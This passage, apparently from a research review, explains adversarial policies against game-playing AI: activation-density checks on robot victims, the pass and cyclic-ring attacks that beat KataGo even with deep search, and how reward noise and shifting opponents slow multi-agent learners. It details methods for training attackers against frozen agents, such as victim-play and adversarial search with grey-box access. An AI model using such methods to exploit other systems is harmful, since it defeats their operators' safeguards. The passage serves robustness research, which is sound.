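Here $w_k$ is the weight of each cloud, $\mu_k$ its centre and $\Sigma_k$ its shape. The fitted model gives a high density $p(h)$ to activations like those it was fitted to and a low density to unusual ones. The comparison used 20,000 time steps against each opponent and held back some games against the original opponent to show what a normal score looks like.

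The adversary produced the least likely activations. Other ordinary opponents scored nearly as high as the held-back games, except in Sumo Humans. But the random opponent's activations were "only slightly more probable" than the adversary's. (In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Gleave remembered this gap as much larger. The paper is the better guide.)

The network was in a highly unusual state against both opponents, but in You Shall Not Pass the runner nearly always beat the randomly moving one and usually lost to the adversary. Being off-distribution is therefore not enough to cause failure. In Sumo Humans, even competent, ordinary opponents produced activations as unlikely as those caused by random movement. Filan suggests this may be because wrestlers have different styles. A safety monitor that flagged every unlikely activation would catch the adversary, but it would also flag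 harmless random movement and some normal wrestlers.

In this test, "off-distribution" means only that a state is unlikely according to a model trained on games against a single opponent. The victim had trained against many opponent versions, so some states that the model scores as very unlikely may have been common in the victim's training.

A second analysis used t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions while keeping similar points close together where possible. One kicker's activations were more scattered on the plot against the random goalkeeper than against an ordinary one, and most scattered against the adversary. This might mean that the adversary pushes the network through a greater variety of states than random movement does. But t-SNE distorts distances and cluster sizes, and Gleave and colleagues chose its main setting because it gave the clearest picture, so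 the scatter is only weak evidence for this.

### Why a trained wriggle beats a random one

None of this explains exactly what goes wrong in the runner's network, and Gleave told Filan he did not think anyone understood it well. His best guess was that self-play teaches a policy to use any feature that helps against its usual opponent. If a goalkeeper's posture shows which way it is about to dive, for example, the kicker learns to adjust its step. An adversary could twist its body until that feature is far larger than it ever was in training, making the kicker adjust so much that it loses its balance.

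Random movement would seldom achieve this, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the opponent can shift each of 24 joint positions by one unit either way, each shift tilts the victim one unit to the left or right, and the tilts add together. An opponent that has learned which way to make each shift can produce a tilt of 24. If it chooses every shift at random, most of the tilts cancel, and the typical total is about $\sqrt{24} \approx 4.9$. If the victim falls at a tilt of 20, a random posture will topple it about once in 28,000 tries. In a real game, even that posture may well do nothing if it lasts only a fraction of a second.

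The example shows how a policy can survive extensive random testing and still have a weakness that an optimiser finds quickly, although real networks do more than add up their inputs. Gleave recounts in the interview that Bansal and colleagues had pushed one of the robots with random forces, and the victims had coped well with that too. The example also allows for accidents. Gleave stresses that a harmless opponent could stumble into a bad posture by chance, which is unlikely in any one game but less so over millions.

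Random and optimised interference differ in a similar way outside games. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (2026), an adversary is trained to find disturbances that upset a landing controller. The paper concludes that testing with random samples alone may overestimate how resilient the controller is, particularly in the final descent. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) applies the idea to a controller that steers the turbines of a wind farm to increase their total power. An expert controller did very well with accurate sensors and held up against one adversary. Against four others, the farm produced little more power than it would have without steering. Both results are only parallels, because disturbances and false sensor readings are not opponents in a shared game.

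### Does a larger body make a larger target?

In the invented example, the tilt an optimised opponent can produce grows in proportion to the number of joint positions it controls. Researchers have found that image classifiers also tend to be easier to fool when their inputs have more dimensions. Gleave and colleagues therefore expected a victim to be more vulnerable when its opponent controls more of the numbers the victim observes.

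They tested this by comparing the two sumo games, since joint positions take up 24 numbers for a humanoid and 15 for an ant. As predicted, the adversary had a much lower win rate in Sumo Ants. In Safe RL Team's replication, the victims in Sumo Ants won 64% of matches against adversaries and 68% against opponents that moved at random, so training had barely helped the attacker.

One comparison between two kinds of body is weak support for a general rule because, as Gleave acknowledged in the interview, ants and humanoids differ in more than the number of joints. An ant has four legs and a low centre of mass, and it stays up if its joints exert a constant force, whereas a humanoid has to keep balancing. An attack that makes the victim lose its balance would be weaker against ants even if both bodies had the same number of joints. Filan proposed a match between an ant and a humanoid, which would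 separate the effect of the attacker's body from that of the victim's. But Gleave and colleagues had used only victims trained by other people, so that nobody could blame the results on bad training, and no such mixed pair was available.

The count of 24 is also open to question. Most of the victims have networks with memory, so an adversary can influence them through a sequence of postures, and there are far more possible sequences than single postures. But a wrestler cannot use all 24 positions freely, because many combinations would make it fall over and lose. The relevant number is probably how many things the adversary can vary without hurting its own chances, and nobody has measured that for these games.

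Czempin and Gleave (2022) ran a cleaner test in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, using Simple Push, a game in which two agents move around a flat area with two landmarks. The defender knows which landmark is the target and tries to stay close to it. The aggressor scores higher the closer it is to the target and the farther away the defender is. It does not know which landmark is the target, so it has to work this out from the defender's movements.

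The standard attack found no adversarial policy in this game. Czempin and Gleave then added a channel that let each agent send its opponent one of 50 tokens at every step. The tokens did not affect how anything moved. When new victims were trained to use the channel, the attack succeeded. After 25 million steps, as much training as the victim had received, an adversarial defender achieved almost twice the return of the ordinary one.

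Both versions of the game had the same bodies, physics and aims, so this supports the claim about dimensions much better than the sumo matches do. But besides adding numbers to the aggressor's observations, the channel gave the defender messages it could vary without leaving the target, as it would have to do to mislead by moving. In a zero-sum game, an ideal player gains nothing by listening to messages its opponent can send freely, and an aggressor that had learned to ignore the tokens would have been as safe as it was without the channel.

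Adversarial training also helped the aggressor less than the defender. An adversarial aggressor needed about 20 million steps to match the ordinary aggressor and was only slightly ahead after 50 million. Czempin and Gleave suspect this is because the defender already knows the target and has little reason to watch its opponent. The aggressor depends on what it sees the other agent do, so it can be misled.

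They also found adversarial policies in a zero-sum version of Laser Tag, the grid game mentioned earlier, which has far fewer dimensions than the robot games. On average the attacker overtook its victim in under 15 million steps. Some victims were hard to beat and others easy, though they differed only in their random seed. An attack can therefore succeed even in a game with few dimensions, and the number of dimensions alone does not predict which victims can be beaten.

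## Why does looking ahead not save a planner?

The robots in the last section act straight from their networks, without checking whether the next step will end in a fall. Programs that play board games try out thousands of continuations before each move, which gives them a chance to spot a coming disaster and avoid it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested whether this search protects KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. Their adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched enough to play well beyond human strength. It still won most games when KataGo examined ten million positions before every move.

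### How KataGo picks a move

In Go, two players take turns placing a stone on a 19-by-19 grid or passing. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called *eyes*, normally cannot be captured, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

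KataGo's network has two main outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning from the current position. KataGo learned both by playing against itself.

Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to grow a tree of possible futures, one position at a time. Each addition starts with a walk down from the current position. At a position $x$ where it is KataGo's turn, the walk goes to the next position $c$ with the highest value of

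$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c \mid x)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value estimate over $c$ and everything the search has examined beyond it, $\pi(c \mid x)$ is the policy's probability for the move leading to $c$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. $S(x)$ and $S(c)$ count the positions in the tree from $x$ and from $c$ onwards. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second favours moves that the policy rates highly but the search has explored little, and it shrinks as the search visits $c$ more often. On the opponent's turn, the walk subtracts the second term instead and picks the lowest total, on the assumption that the opponent is trying to beat KataGo.

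When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds that position and runs the network on it. It then includes the network's estimate in the average for every position on the path back to the start. If the new position ends the game, the program uses the real result instead of an estimate. Once the search has used up its visits, KataGo chooses a move, strongly preferring those with the most visits.

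Without any search, KataGo plays its policy output directly, at about the level of a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues estimate that it passes the best humans at around 128 visits per move and is over 600 rating points ahead of them at 512. (They got there by chaining together results between programs, so the exact figures are soft, but nobody seriously doubts that 4,096 visits is superhuman.)

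### Putting the victim inside the attacker's search

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to beat KataGo using the program's own training method, but the adversary played every game against a frozen KataGo. They call this *victim-play*. The adversary learns only from its own turns, since learning from KataGo's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo.

The search must change as well, because ordinary tree search uses the searcher's own network to predict the opponent's moves, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy. An adversary that searched this way would discard any trap that it would not fall into itself. *Adversarial MCTS* therefore predicts the victim's moves with the victim's own network, in this case KataGo's. In its sampling form, the search draws a move from KataGo's policy output on KataGo's turns and applies the usual selection rule on the adversary's turns. This requires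 grey-box access, meaning that the attacker must be able to run the victim's network on any position but does not need to see its weights.

The sampling form models the victim perfectly if the victim doesn't search, but underestimates a victim that does. A recursive form fixes this by running a complete victim search at every point in the tree where the victim is to move. But an adversary using 600 visits against a victim using 4,096 would then need up to about 2.5 million visits for a single move, so Wang and colleagues trained with the sampling form and kept the recursive one mainly for tests.

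Even a rough version of the recursive form seems to help. In 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, the sampling adversary lost nine, five of them after holding a winning position. When Wang and colleagues reran the search for those five with a simulated victim that also searched, the adversary found the right move each time. In some of the positions, the simulated victim needed only a small fraction of the real victim's visits.

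The adversary's network starts from random weights. Starting from KataGo's weights would have broken the access rules, and might have produced just another strong Go player. But a random network loses to KataGo essentially every time, and an attacker that never wins has little to learn from. KataGo's training method reduces this problem because it also trains the network to predict things like who will own each point at the end, which it can learn from lost games as well as from won ones.

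The adversary was also trained with a curriculum. It first played an early, weak snapshot of KataGo and moved on to a later one when it was winning more than half its games. After the adversary reached the final network, the curriculum raised KataGo's search in stages up to 131,072 visits, and the adversary had to win 75% of games to advance.

### Passing too early

The first adversary this produced won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took 20.4 days of work on one graphics processor, 0.13% of what KataGo's training took. The adversary secures one corner of the board and leaves stones scattered through the large area that KataGo controls. Human players would agree that the scattered stones are dead and remove them before counting. The computer rules in these games have no such step, and they don't count an area as territory if it still contains enemy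 stones. KataGo needs to capture those stones before the game ends, but it passes, the adversary passes too, and the adversary wins on points.

KataGo lost to the pass attack under the rules it was set up to play by. Some observers suggested that it was following human etiquette, but Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its options for human-style play, that its network receives the rules as an input, and that it had trained on close variants of these rules more than on any others. Still, the attack looks like a trick with the rules, and a club player watching would say that KataGo had won, so losing to this attack alone would be a fairly minor failure.

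The effect on the value estimate is more severe. In 247 of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, when the true figure was 1.2%. It predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move from losing by about 86. The adversary's much smaller network estimated its own chance at 98.6%, which was almost exactly right, so a neural network can evaluate such positions accurately if it has trained on them.

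A small amount of search fixes this fault. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the sampling adversary's win rate fell to 15%. The recursive form won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16, and neither form could exploit KataGo at 32 or more. This is probably because two passes in a row end the game, so the search can reach the end within two moves and use the real result instead of the network's estimate.

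The same fault also let an erratic opponent defeat a strong policy, which is rare. Wang and colleagues wrote simple bots, including one that plays random legal moves as near the edge of the board as it can. Playing as White, which gets bonus points for moving second, this bot won 45% of its games against the final KataGo network without search. A snapshot from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, also playing without search, lost every game to that bot and to one that played random moves anywhere. Four visits of search were enough to make both networks much harder to beat.

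Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had legal moves left outside its own secure territory. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. But passing is the right move in some positions, and another adversary learned to steer the patched program into them. When the researchers repeated the whole attack against the patched KataGo, the adversary learned a much more serious attack.

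### A ring of stones

The new *cyclic adversary* wins by capturing stones, so the scoring rules can't explain its wins. Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which KataGo plays Black. The adversary opens so poorly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning is over 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary starts a small group in one quarter of the board. The group looks dead by normal standards. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join into a ring.

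From move 74, the adversary used its "dead" stones to help surround the ring in turn, which took more than 100 moves. During that time, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that someone who had played for a few months might find, but it played elsewhere. After move 189, it could no longer save the ring or the game.

These are the adversary's win rates against the unpatched KataGo, with the adversary using 600 visits per move throughout:

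| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

The figures against the patched version were 100% without search and 95.7% at 4,096 visits, so the patch did not create the weakness. The drop between one and ten million visits in the last two rows could be chance, because a result of 72% over 50 games is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Wang and colleagues also had to split the longest searches over 1,024 parallel threads, which makes each visit somewhat less useful. Even so, search is not a practical defence, since ten million visits take over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

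The adversary usually wins or loses by a wide margin. Of the ten sample games at 4,096 visits on FAR AI's website *Adversarial policies in Go*, it won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. Its losses are large because it relies entirely on one capture, which leaves it with nothing if the capture fails.

The cyclic adversary is also a bad Go player. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat both adversaries. The cyclic adversary then played more than 2,300 games over a month on a public Go server and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. It still modelled its opponents as KataGo in those games, which probably weakened its play. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have changed much, because their adversaries often did badly even against other snapshots of KataGo.

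The attack also took a lot of computing. Training the cyclic adversary used 14% as much as training KataGo, although an earlier snapshot, at 7.6%, already won 94% of games against the patched version at 4,096 visits. Much of the computing went into running the victim, because late in the curriculum KataGo did a long search for every move. The adversary played about a million training games, less than 2% of KataGo's total.

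### Why thousands of visits repeat one mistake

For most of each game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring. In one game against a human attacker, KataGo could no longer save the ring at move 189, and it resigned at move 237.

Averaging over many positions reduces independent random errors but not an error that the positions share. Suppose the network's error in each position is a shared part $b$ plus an independent random part with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average over $n$ positions then has an error of $b$ plus a random part with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and 4,096 visits, the random part shrinks to about 0.003, while $b$ stays the same. If the network evaluates the ring as safe, it will make that mistake in nearly every position where the ring is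 still on the board, and those are nearly all the positions that the search examines.

An invented example shows how hard this is to overcome. KataGo must choose between a move that saves the ring and a move elsewhere that wins a few more points but lets the ring die. The network scores the saving move at 0.93 and the losing move at 0.97, because it thinks the ring is safe either way. Only positions in which the adversary has already captured the ring get the right score, which is close to 0. If a fraction $f$ of the visits beyond the losing move reach such positions, the average there is

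$$0.97\,(1-f),$$

and it drops to 0.93 when $f = 0.04/0.97$, or about 4.1%. If practically all of a 4,096-visit search goes into the losing move, 169 visits must reach the capture before the saving move has the better average.

Even that many visits are unlikely, because little directs the search toward the capture. Suppose the capture takes three more moves by the adversary, and the search gives the right move a tenth of its visits each time. Then only one visit in a thousand reaches the capture, about four in all, and the average falls from 0.970 to 0.969.

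These proportions shift as the search goes on. Once the search finds a capture, the selection rule sends more visits towards it, because on the opponent's turns the rule favours the moves that are worst for KataGo. This lowers the average score of the position just before the capture. But one move earlier it is KataGo's turn, and the search switches to another reply, which also scores 0.97 until the search refutes it. The correction has to move back to the actual choice one move at a time, and each extra move between the mistake and the capture multiplies the amount of search needed.

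Wang and colleagues did not count visits in this way, but several of their findings fit the explanation. Midway through training, the adversary's traps worked against KataGo without search but almost never when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. In those games KataGo could typically have saved its stones until just before the capture, so a short search was enough to detect the threat. The adversary began to beat strong search consistently only near the end of training, when it had learned to build rings that could no longer be saved several moves before their capture.

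The traps that beat a deeper search were also deeper on average. In 25 games that adversaries won against a lightly searching KataGo, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In 25 games won against KataGo at ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. Some of this difference is selection, because the adversaries were at different stages of training and a deep search would have escaped the shallow traps, but the comparison still shows which traps work against a deep search.

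More search helps KataGo, but it does not always save it. A Go expert on the team picked ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. Those games were against an older adversary, which had trained only against opponents with at most 256 visits. The team then took five lost positions from games that KataGo had played at a million visits and gave it a billion visits for each. It chose a losing move in all five. With unlimited search, KataGo would never make a mistake, but a billion visits is about a hundred times what programs use in tournaments against each other.

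Go programmers already knew a milder form of the problem from the *ladder*, a chase across the board that beginners learn early. A ladder has almost no branches but can run for dozens of moves, and Go programs have misjudged ladders even with thousands of visits. KataGo avoids this only because its developer, David Wu, wrote a separate routine that works out ladders and passes the result to the network. Developers can write such routines only for weaknesses they already know about.

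### Why rings?

In the discussion under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, David Wu proposed an explanation for the error itself. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board receives information only from its immediate neighbours. To count the liberties of a long group, the network has to pass a running total from stone to stone, layer after layer. A stone might receive a count of three liberties from its eastern neighbour, add one of its own and pass a count of four to the west.

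Passing a running total of liberties from stone to stone works for a chain that has ends or branches like a tree, but in a ring the message never reaches an end. If a ring of twenty stones has four liberties, the total after two laps is eight, and the group seems twice as safe as it is. A correct method would have to track which liberties it had already counted, which takes more of the network's capacity and is harder to learn.

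Training put almost no pressure on the network to learn a better method. In a message that a forum user quotes (luigi, in *Ars Technica article about go*), David Wu estimates that the faulty method gives the right answer on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. Even when a large ring occurs, it often has enough real liberties or eyes to survive. Training likewise put almost no pressure on the invented runner to learn how to handle prone blockers.

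It remains a hypothesis. David Wu said he was over 70% confident in the general idea but had no explicit evidence or confirmation for it. He and others have, however, tested the role of the ring. In many positions that KataGo misjudges, Wu edited the stones so that the ring no longer closed but the group inside stayed surrounded, and the misjudgement went away.

Wang and colleagues did the same with pairs of positions that differ by as little as one stone. Completing or breaking the ring did not change the best move or the safety of any group, but it could change KataGo's evaluation dramatically. A few channels in layer 26 of the network responded very differently to the two versions. When the ring was already broken elsewhere, so that the same kind of edit could not complete or break it, those channels did not respond.

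Closed rings cause the error, and this is about as well established as anything in this field. The tests don't show whether the network counts liberties twice, because they would give the same results if rings caused the error for some other reason.

A later result suggests that convolution isn't the only cause. FAR AI trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, in which distant points on the board can exchange information directly, and it was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack. This doesn't refute David Wu, who had said in the LessWrong discussion that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. But it is some evidence that the vulnerability owes less to the network's design and more to the scarcity of rings in the training games, which both kinds of network have in common.

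### Other programs, and a human attacker

If the cause is scarce data, programs that trained separately should share the weakness. The cyclic adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search simulated KataGo even when it played other programs. It still won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both running at superhuman strength.

Those are low rates, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion at first took them as a sign that only KataGo was at fault. Tony Wang, the first author of the Go paper, answered that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top human would rank among the best 250 players alive. This adversary, by contrast, loses to weak amateurs. David Wu added that Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo had all misjudged rings badly in test positions he tried, and the commenter withdrew the objection.

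Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang's team, studied the adversary's games and then carried out the attack himself, without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on a public Go server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would practically never lose to anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched with 100,000 visits per move.

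He follows the adversary's method. He builds a small group for the program to surround, surrounds the resulting ring, and makes the capture certain before the program reacts. At the same time, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Other players have since beaten several top programs in the same way.

Pelrine's success shows that a person can use the attack on KataGo without following an exact sequence of moves. Win rates alone could not have shown this, because the attack might have depended on some obscure arrangement of stones, much as the adversaries in the robot games won with postures that nobody could describe as a plan. Pelrine also needed no access to the network he was playing, so an attacker could study an open program and then use what it learned against a closed one.

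### Two more attacks on Go programs

A second group independently found a similar weakness. In *Approximate exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) trained a challenger against a copy of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo follows. Their approach closely resembles victim-play. The challenger's search uses the opponent's policy, and the opponent searches more as training goes on. Wang and colleagues, who discuss the work as concurrent with their own, report that the challenger won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits.

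That victim's strength is uncertain because it has no public record against humans or KataGo. Wang and colleagues' estimates range from the level of a top-300 human to slightly superhuman, depending on which program they compare it with. The study is therefore better evidence that the method works on another program than that it works on a superhuman one.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, altered Go positions instead of playing a game against the agent. They looked for two extra moves that barely change the chance of winning estimated by KataGo with 800 visits. With those moves added, KataGo with up to about 50 visits could play badly.

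Wang and colleagues object that such positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves as input, and the added moves imply that KataGo has just played a seemingly poor move. An attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. The objection is fair as a point about what an opponent could do in a real game, but the positions still show how much a shallow search depends on the network's initial assessment.

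Wang's team built an artificial position in which Black has several separate columns of stones. Black wins by connecting two columns whenever White plays between them, and connecting any pair otherwise. A human can follow this rule easily, but when KataGo played both sides from this position, it lost 40% of the games as Black, presumably because one mistake in a long series of replies is enough to lose.

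### When the planner also learns the rules

KataGo searches with the real rules of Go, so every position in its search tree could arise in a game, though its network may misjudge some of them. Outside board games, a planner seldom has exact rules to search with. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learns a substitute. Its network turns an observation into a list of numbers, predicts how each action would change them, and uses the result to predict the reward, the value and the policy. It doesn't have to predict what the board or the screen will look like.

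*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that such a model generalises poorly when evaluating policies unlike the ones that produced its training data, which limits how much planning can improve on the policy. The policy term in the selection rule reduces this problem by keeping the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

That protection may be much weaker against a strange opponent. In a two-player game, the policy term also determines which of the opponent's replies the search explores. It would give an adversary's odd moves low probabilities, so the search would visit them rarely and, when it did, would rely on the model where it is least accurate. This is an inference, since the study did not examine hostile opponents.

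MuZero also lacks what protected KataGo from the pass attack. KataGo needed only a few visits because two passes end the game, and its search then uses the true result. MuZero's search instead uses the network's own estimate at the end of a game, as it does everywhere else. If that estimate is wrong, searching to the end of the game won't correct it.

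## How does other agents' behaviour make reward less informative?

Reward changes an agent's behaviour only while the agent is learning. A learning agent compares the rewards that followed different actions and shifts towards the actions that did better. If other agents make that comparison less reliable, it learns slowly or learns the wrong thing. Once the agent is frozen, the points it wins or loses have no effect on its next move, which depends on predictions of reward that its network learned earlier. Opponents can lead it into situations where those predictions are wrong, as they did with KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning, but that is a different failure from uninformative reward and needs different evidence.

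The reward itself is genuine in all the cases below. Nobody alters it on its way to the learner, as happens in reward poisoning.

### Noise from other agents

A learner's reward often depends on what every agent did. Suppose ten agents share a team reward, and each can take a good action or a bad one, with the good one worth one point more. While one agent compares the two actions, the other nine are still exploring, so each adds or subtracts a point at random. Their combined contribution has a standard deviation of 3 points, which easily hides a difference of 1. To make that difference as large as two standard errors, the agent has to try each action about 72 times. In a team of a hundred, it has to try each about 792 times.

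Researchers call this the multi-agent credit-assignment problem. In the words of *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021), each agent "has to deduce its own contributions from the team reward". The policy-gradient method described earlier is exposed to it because it multiplies every move an agent made by the return of the whole episode. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) splits the variance of one agent's gradient estimate into two parts, following an analysis in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021):

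$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_i) \approx \sigma^2_{\text{self}} + (N-1)\,\sigma^2_{\text{others}}$$

The first part comes from the agent's own exploration and the second from the other $N-1$ agents' choices. The 2026 paper confirms the linear growth in a congestion game, where agents compete for shared capacity. Keeping the error constant requires the number of episodes used for each update to grow in proportion to the number of agents.

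The shared reward also gets noisier as agents are added to teams of language models. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compares the shared reward with an individual signal, which estimates how removing one agent would change the team's result. For one role in the team, the individual signal had 0.41 times the noise of the shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine. The nine-agent teams contained identical copies of an agent, each learning from a different signal, so the team's good or bad luck affected all the copies. The copy with the individual signal did better than the one with the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. With three agents, a less noisy signal had brought no improvement, presumably because the shared reward was not yet noisy enough to matter.

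Noise can grow much faster than this when a reward requires everyone to get something right at once. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, prove this for a very simple game. Each of $N$ agents chooses 0 or 1, once. Agent $i$ chooses 1 with probability $\theta_i$, and all agents start at $\theta_i = 0.5$. The reward $R$ is 1 if every agent chooses 1, and 0 otherwise. From a single round, agent $i$'s gradient estimate is

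$$\hat g_i = R\left(\frac{a_i}{\theta_i} - \frac{1-a_i}{1-\theta_i}\right).$$

At $\theta_i = 0.5$ the bracket equals 2 if the agent chose 1 and −2 if it chose 0. But $R$ is zero unless everyone chose 1, so the estimate is 2 for every agent with probability $0.5^N$ and zero the rest of the time. The expected reward is the product of all the $\theta_j$, which increases with each of them, so the true gradient is positive for every agent. A single round therefore gives a step in the right direction with probability

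$$P\big(\langle \hat g, \nabla J\rangle > 0\big) = 0.5^N.$$

With ten agents that is one round in 1,024, and with twenty it is one in about a million.

As Lowe and colleagues state the proposition, the agents also earn the reward when they all choose 0. In that game the true gradient at the starting point is zero, because the effects of the two ways of agreeing cancel out, so there is no right direction to find. The proof instead uses the reward described above, for which the result holds.

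In the unsuccessful rounds, the step is zero rather than wrong, so the agents' policies don't change. An algorithm that first subtracts the average reward would take tiny steps in those rounds, about half of them in the right direction. Its chance of a correct step would be about one half for a team of any size, but it would learn hardly any faster. A better measure is the size of the true gradient compared with the random variation around it. That ratio also shrinks exponentially as the team grows, to about 0.03 for ten agents. The variance in this example falls too, as Lowe and colleagues point out, but the gradient falls faster.

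They also ran an experiment in which one agent's mistakes make the other's reward misleading. A speaker sees which of three coloured landmarks is the target and sends a signal to a listener, which has to move to that landmark. If the speaker sends the right signal while the listener is still moving in the wrong direction, the speaker gets a poor reward for a correct action. After 25,000 episodes, the best of five standard algorithms reached the target 32% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The listener had learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks.

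Lowe and colleagues' algorithm, MADDPG, trains each agent with a value function that takes every agent's observations and actions as input. The agents use this function only during training. Agents trained this way with the same reward reached the target 84% of the time. The reward contained enough information, but an agent could use it only if it knew what its partner had done.

None of the other agents in these examples is trying to harm the learner. In You Shall Not Pass, its opponent's random movement had little effect on the runner's frozen policy, but random choices by other agents can stop a learner from making progress.

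### When experience goes out of date

Averaging over many episodes removes noise only if the episodes describe the same situation. When the other agents change their policies, the same action in the same state starts to have different consequences. This *non-stationarity* undermines experience replay, a standard technique in which an agent stores past episodes and learns from them repeatedly, because the stored episodes record how the other agents used to behave.

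Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, give the example of an opponent at rock-paper-scissors who plays rock for the first half of $K$ games and paper for the second half. A learner that always plays the move that would have earned the most on average so far soon settles on paper and wins. After the switch, paper only draws and scissors would win every time. But scissors would have lost the first $K/2$ games, all of which paper would have won. It would need $K$ more games to catch up and only $K/2$ remain, so the learner plays paper to the end.

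Theorists measure such failures by *regret*. If $\mu^k$ and $\nu^k$ are the learner's and the opponent's policies in episode $k$, and $V$ is the learner's expected return, the regret after $K$ episodes is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) = \max_{\mu} \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^{\mu,\nu^k} - V^{\mu^k,\nu^k}\right).$$

Regret measures how far the learner falls short of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. This standard is fairly modest, because the best single policy may itself miss many wins. In the example, that policy is to play paper throughout, so the learner has almost no regret despite missing $K/2$ easy wins.

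In games with several steps, no algorithm can guarantee even this much without an enormous number of episodes. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, consider a learner that sees the state and its own reward but not the opponent's actions. For every episode length $H$ of at least 2, they construct a game in which any algorithm's regret is at least of order

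$$\min\{\sqrt{2^H K},\; K\}.$$

The game is small, with at most two states at each step, two actions for the learner and four for the opponent. Yet the learner keeps falling short by a roughly constant amount per episode until it has played around $2^H$ episodes, or about a billion for $H = 30$.

The game works like a combination lock whose combination is a secret, unchanging string of bits. At each step, one of the two states is on the winning track and the other is off it, and a single wrong action takes the learner off the track for the rest of the episode. A fixed rule, based on the combination and the current state, gives the right action every time. But the opponent randomly redraws which states are on the track in each episode. The learner is therefore equally likely to see either state whatever it does, so the states don't show whether its last action was right. Only the final reward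 depends on the combination. The right rule earns the reward half the time and any other rule earns it somewhat less often, so the learner has to test $2^H$ possibilities using noisy rewards.

The problem remains even when the learner sees the opponent's actions. Liu and colleagues prove that regret in this setting can be at least of order $\min\{K, 2^H\}$ against an opponent with a fixed policy that depends on the episode's history. The lower bound is of order $\min\{K, 2^H\}/H$ against an opponent that picks at random, before each episode, from $H$ policies that depend only on the current state. In both cases the opponent's plan acts as a hidden part of the state, which the learner can only partly infer from the actions. If the opponent discloses its whole policy after every episode, the learner can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ against the best policy that depends only on the current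 state. Finding the right moves can still take an impractical amount of computing, even if the learner knows the game and the short list of policies from which the opponent picks.

Learning is easier against a fixed opponent that responds only to the current state, such as a frozen victim without memory. If the victim kept learning, both it and the attacker would have to deal with an opponent that can change.

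These theorems show that hard games exist, so no guarantee can cover every game and opponent, but they don't show that ordinary opponents behave like combination locks. The opponent in Tian and colleagues' proof draws its policy at random, but it isn't erratic in the ordinary sense, because the game and the opponent's set of policies are designed together to hide the combination.

An easier target for the learner is the minimax value, the reward it could guarantee against the worst possible opponent. In rock-paper-scissors that means breaking even, so the learner could meet this target without exploiting the opponent's habit of playing rock. Tian and colleagues give an algorithm that never sees the opponent's actions, yet its total shortfall from the minimax value over $K$ episodes grows only as $K^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for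 Uninformed Markov Games*, improve this to $\sqrt{K}$ when the opponent keeps to one policy. The rate worsens gradually to $K^{2/3}$ the more the opponent changes. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, the shortfall would be 1,000 points at the $\sqrt{K}$ rate and 10,000 at the $K^{2/3}$ rate.

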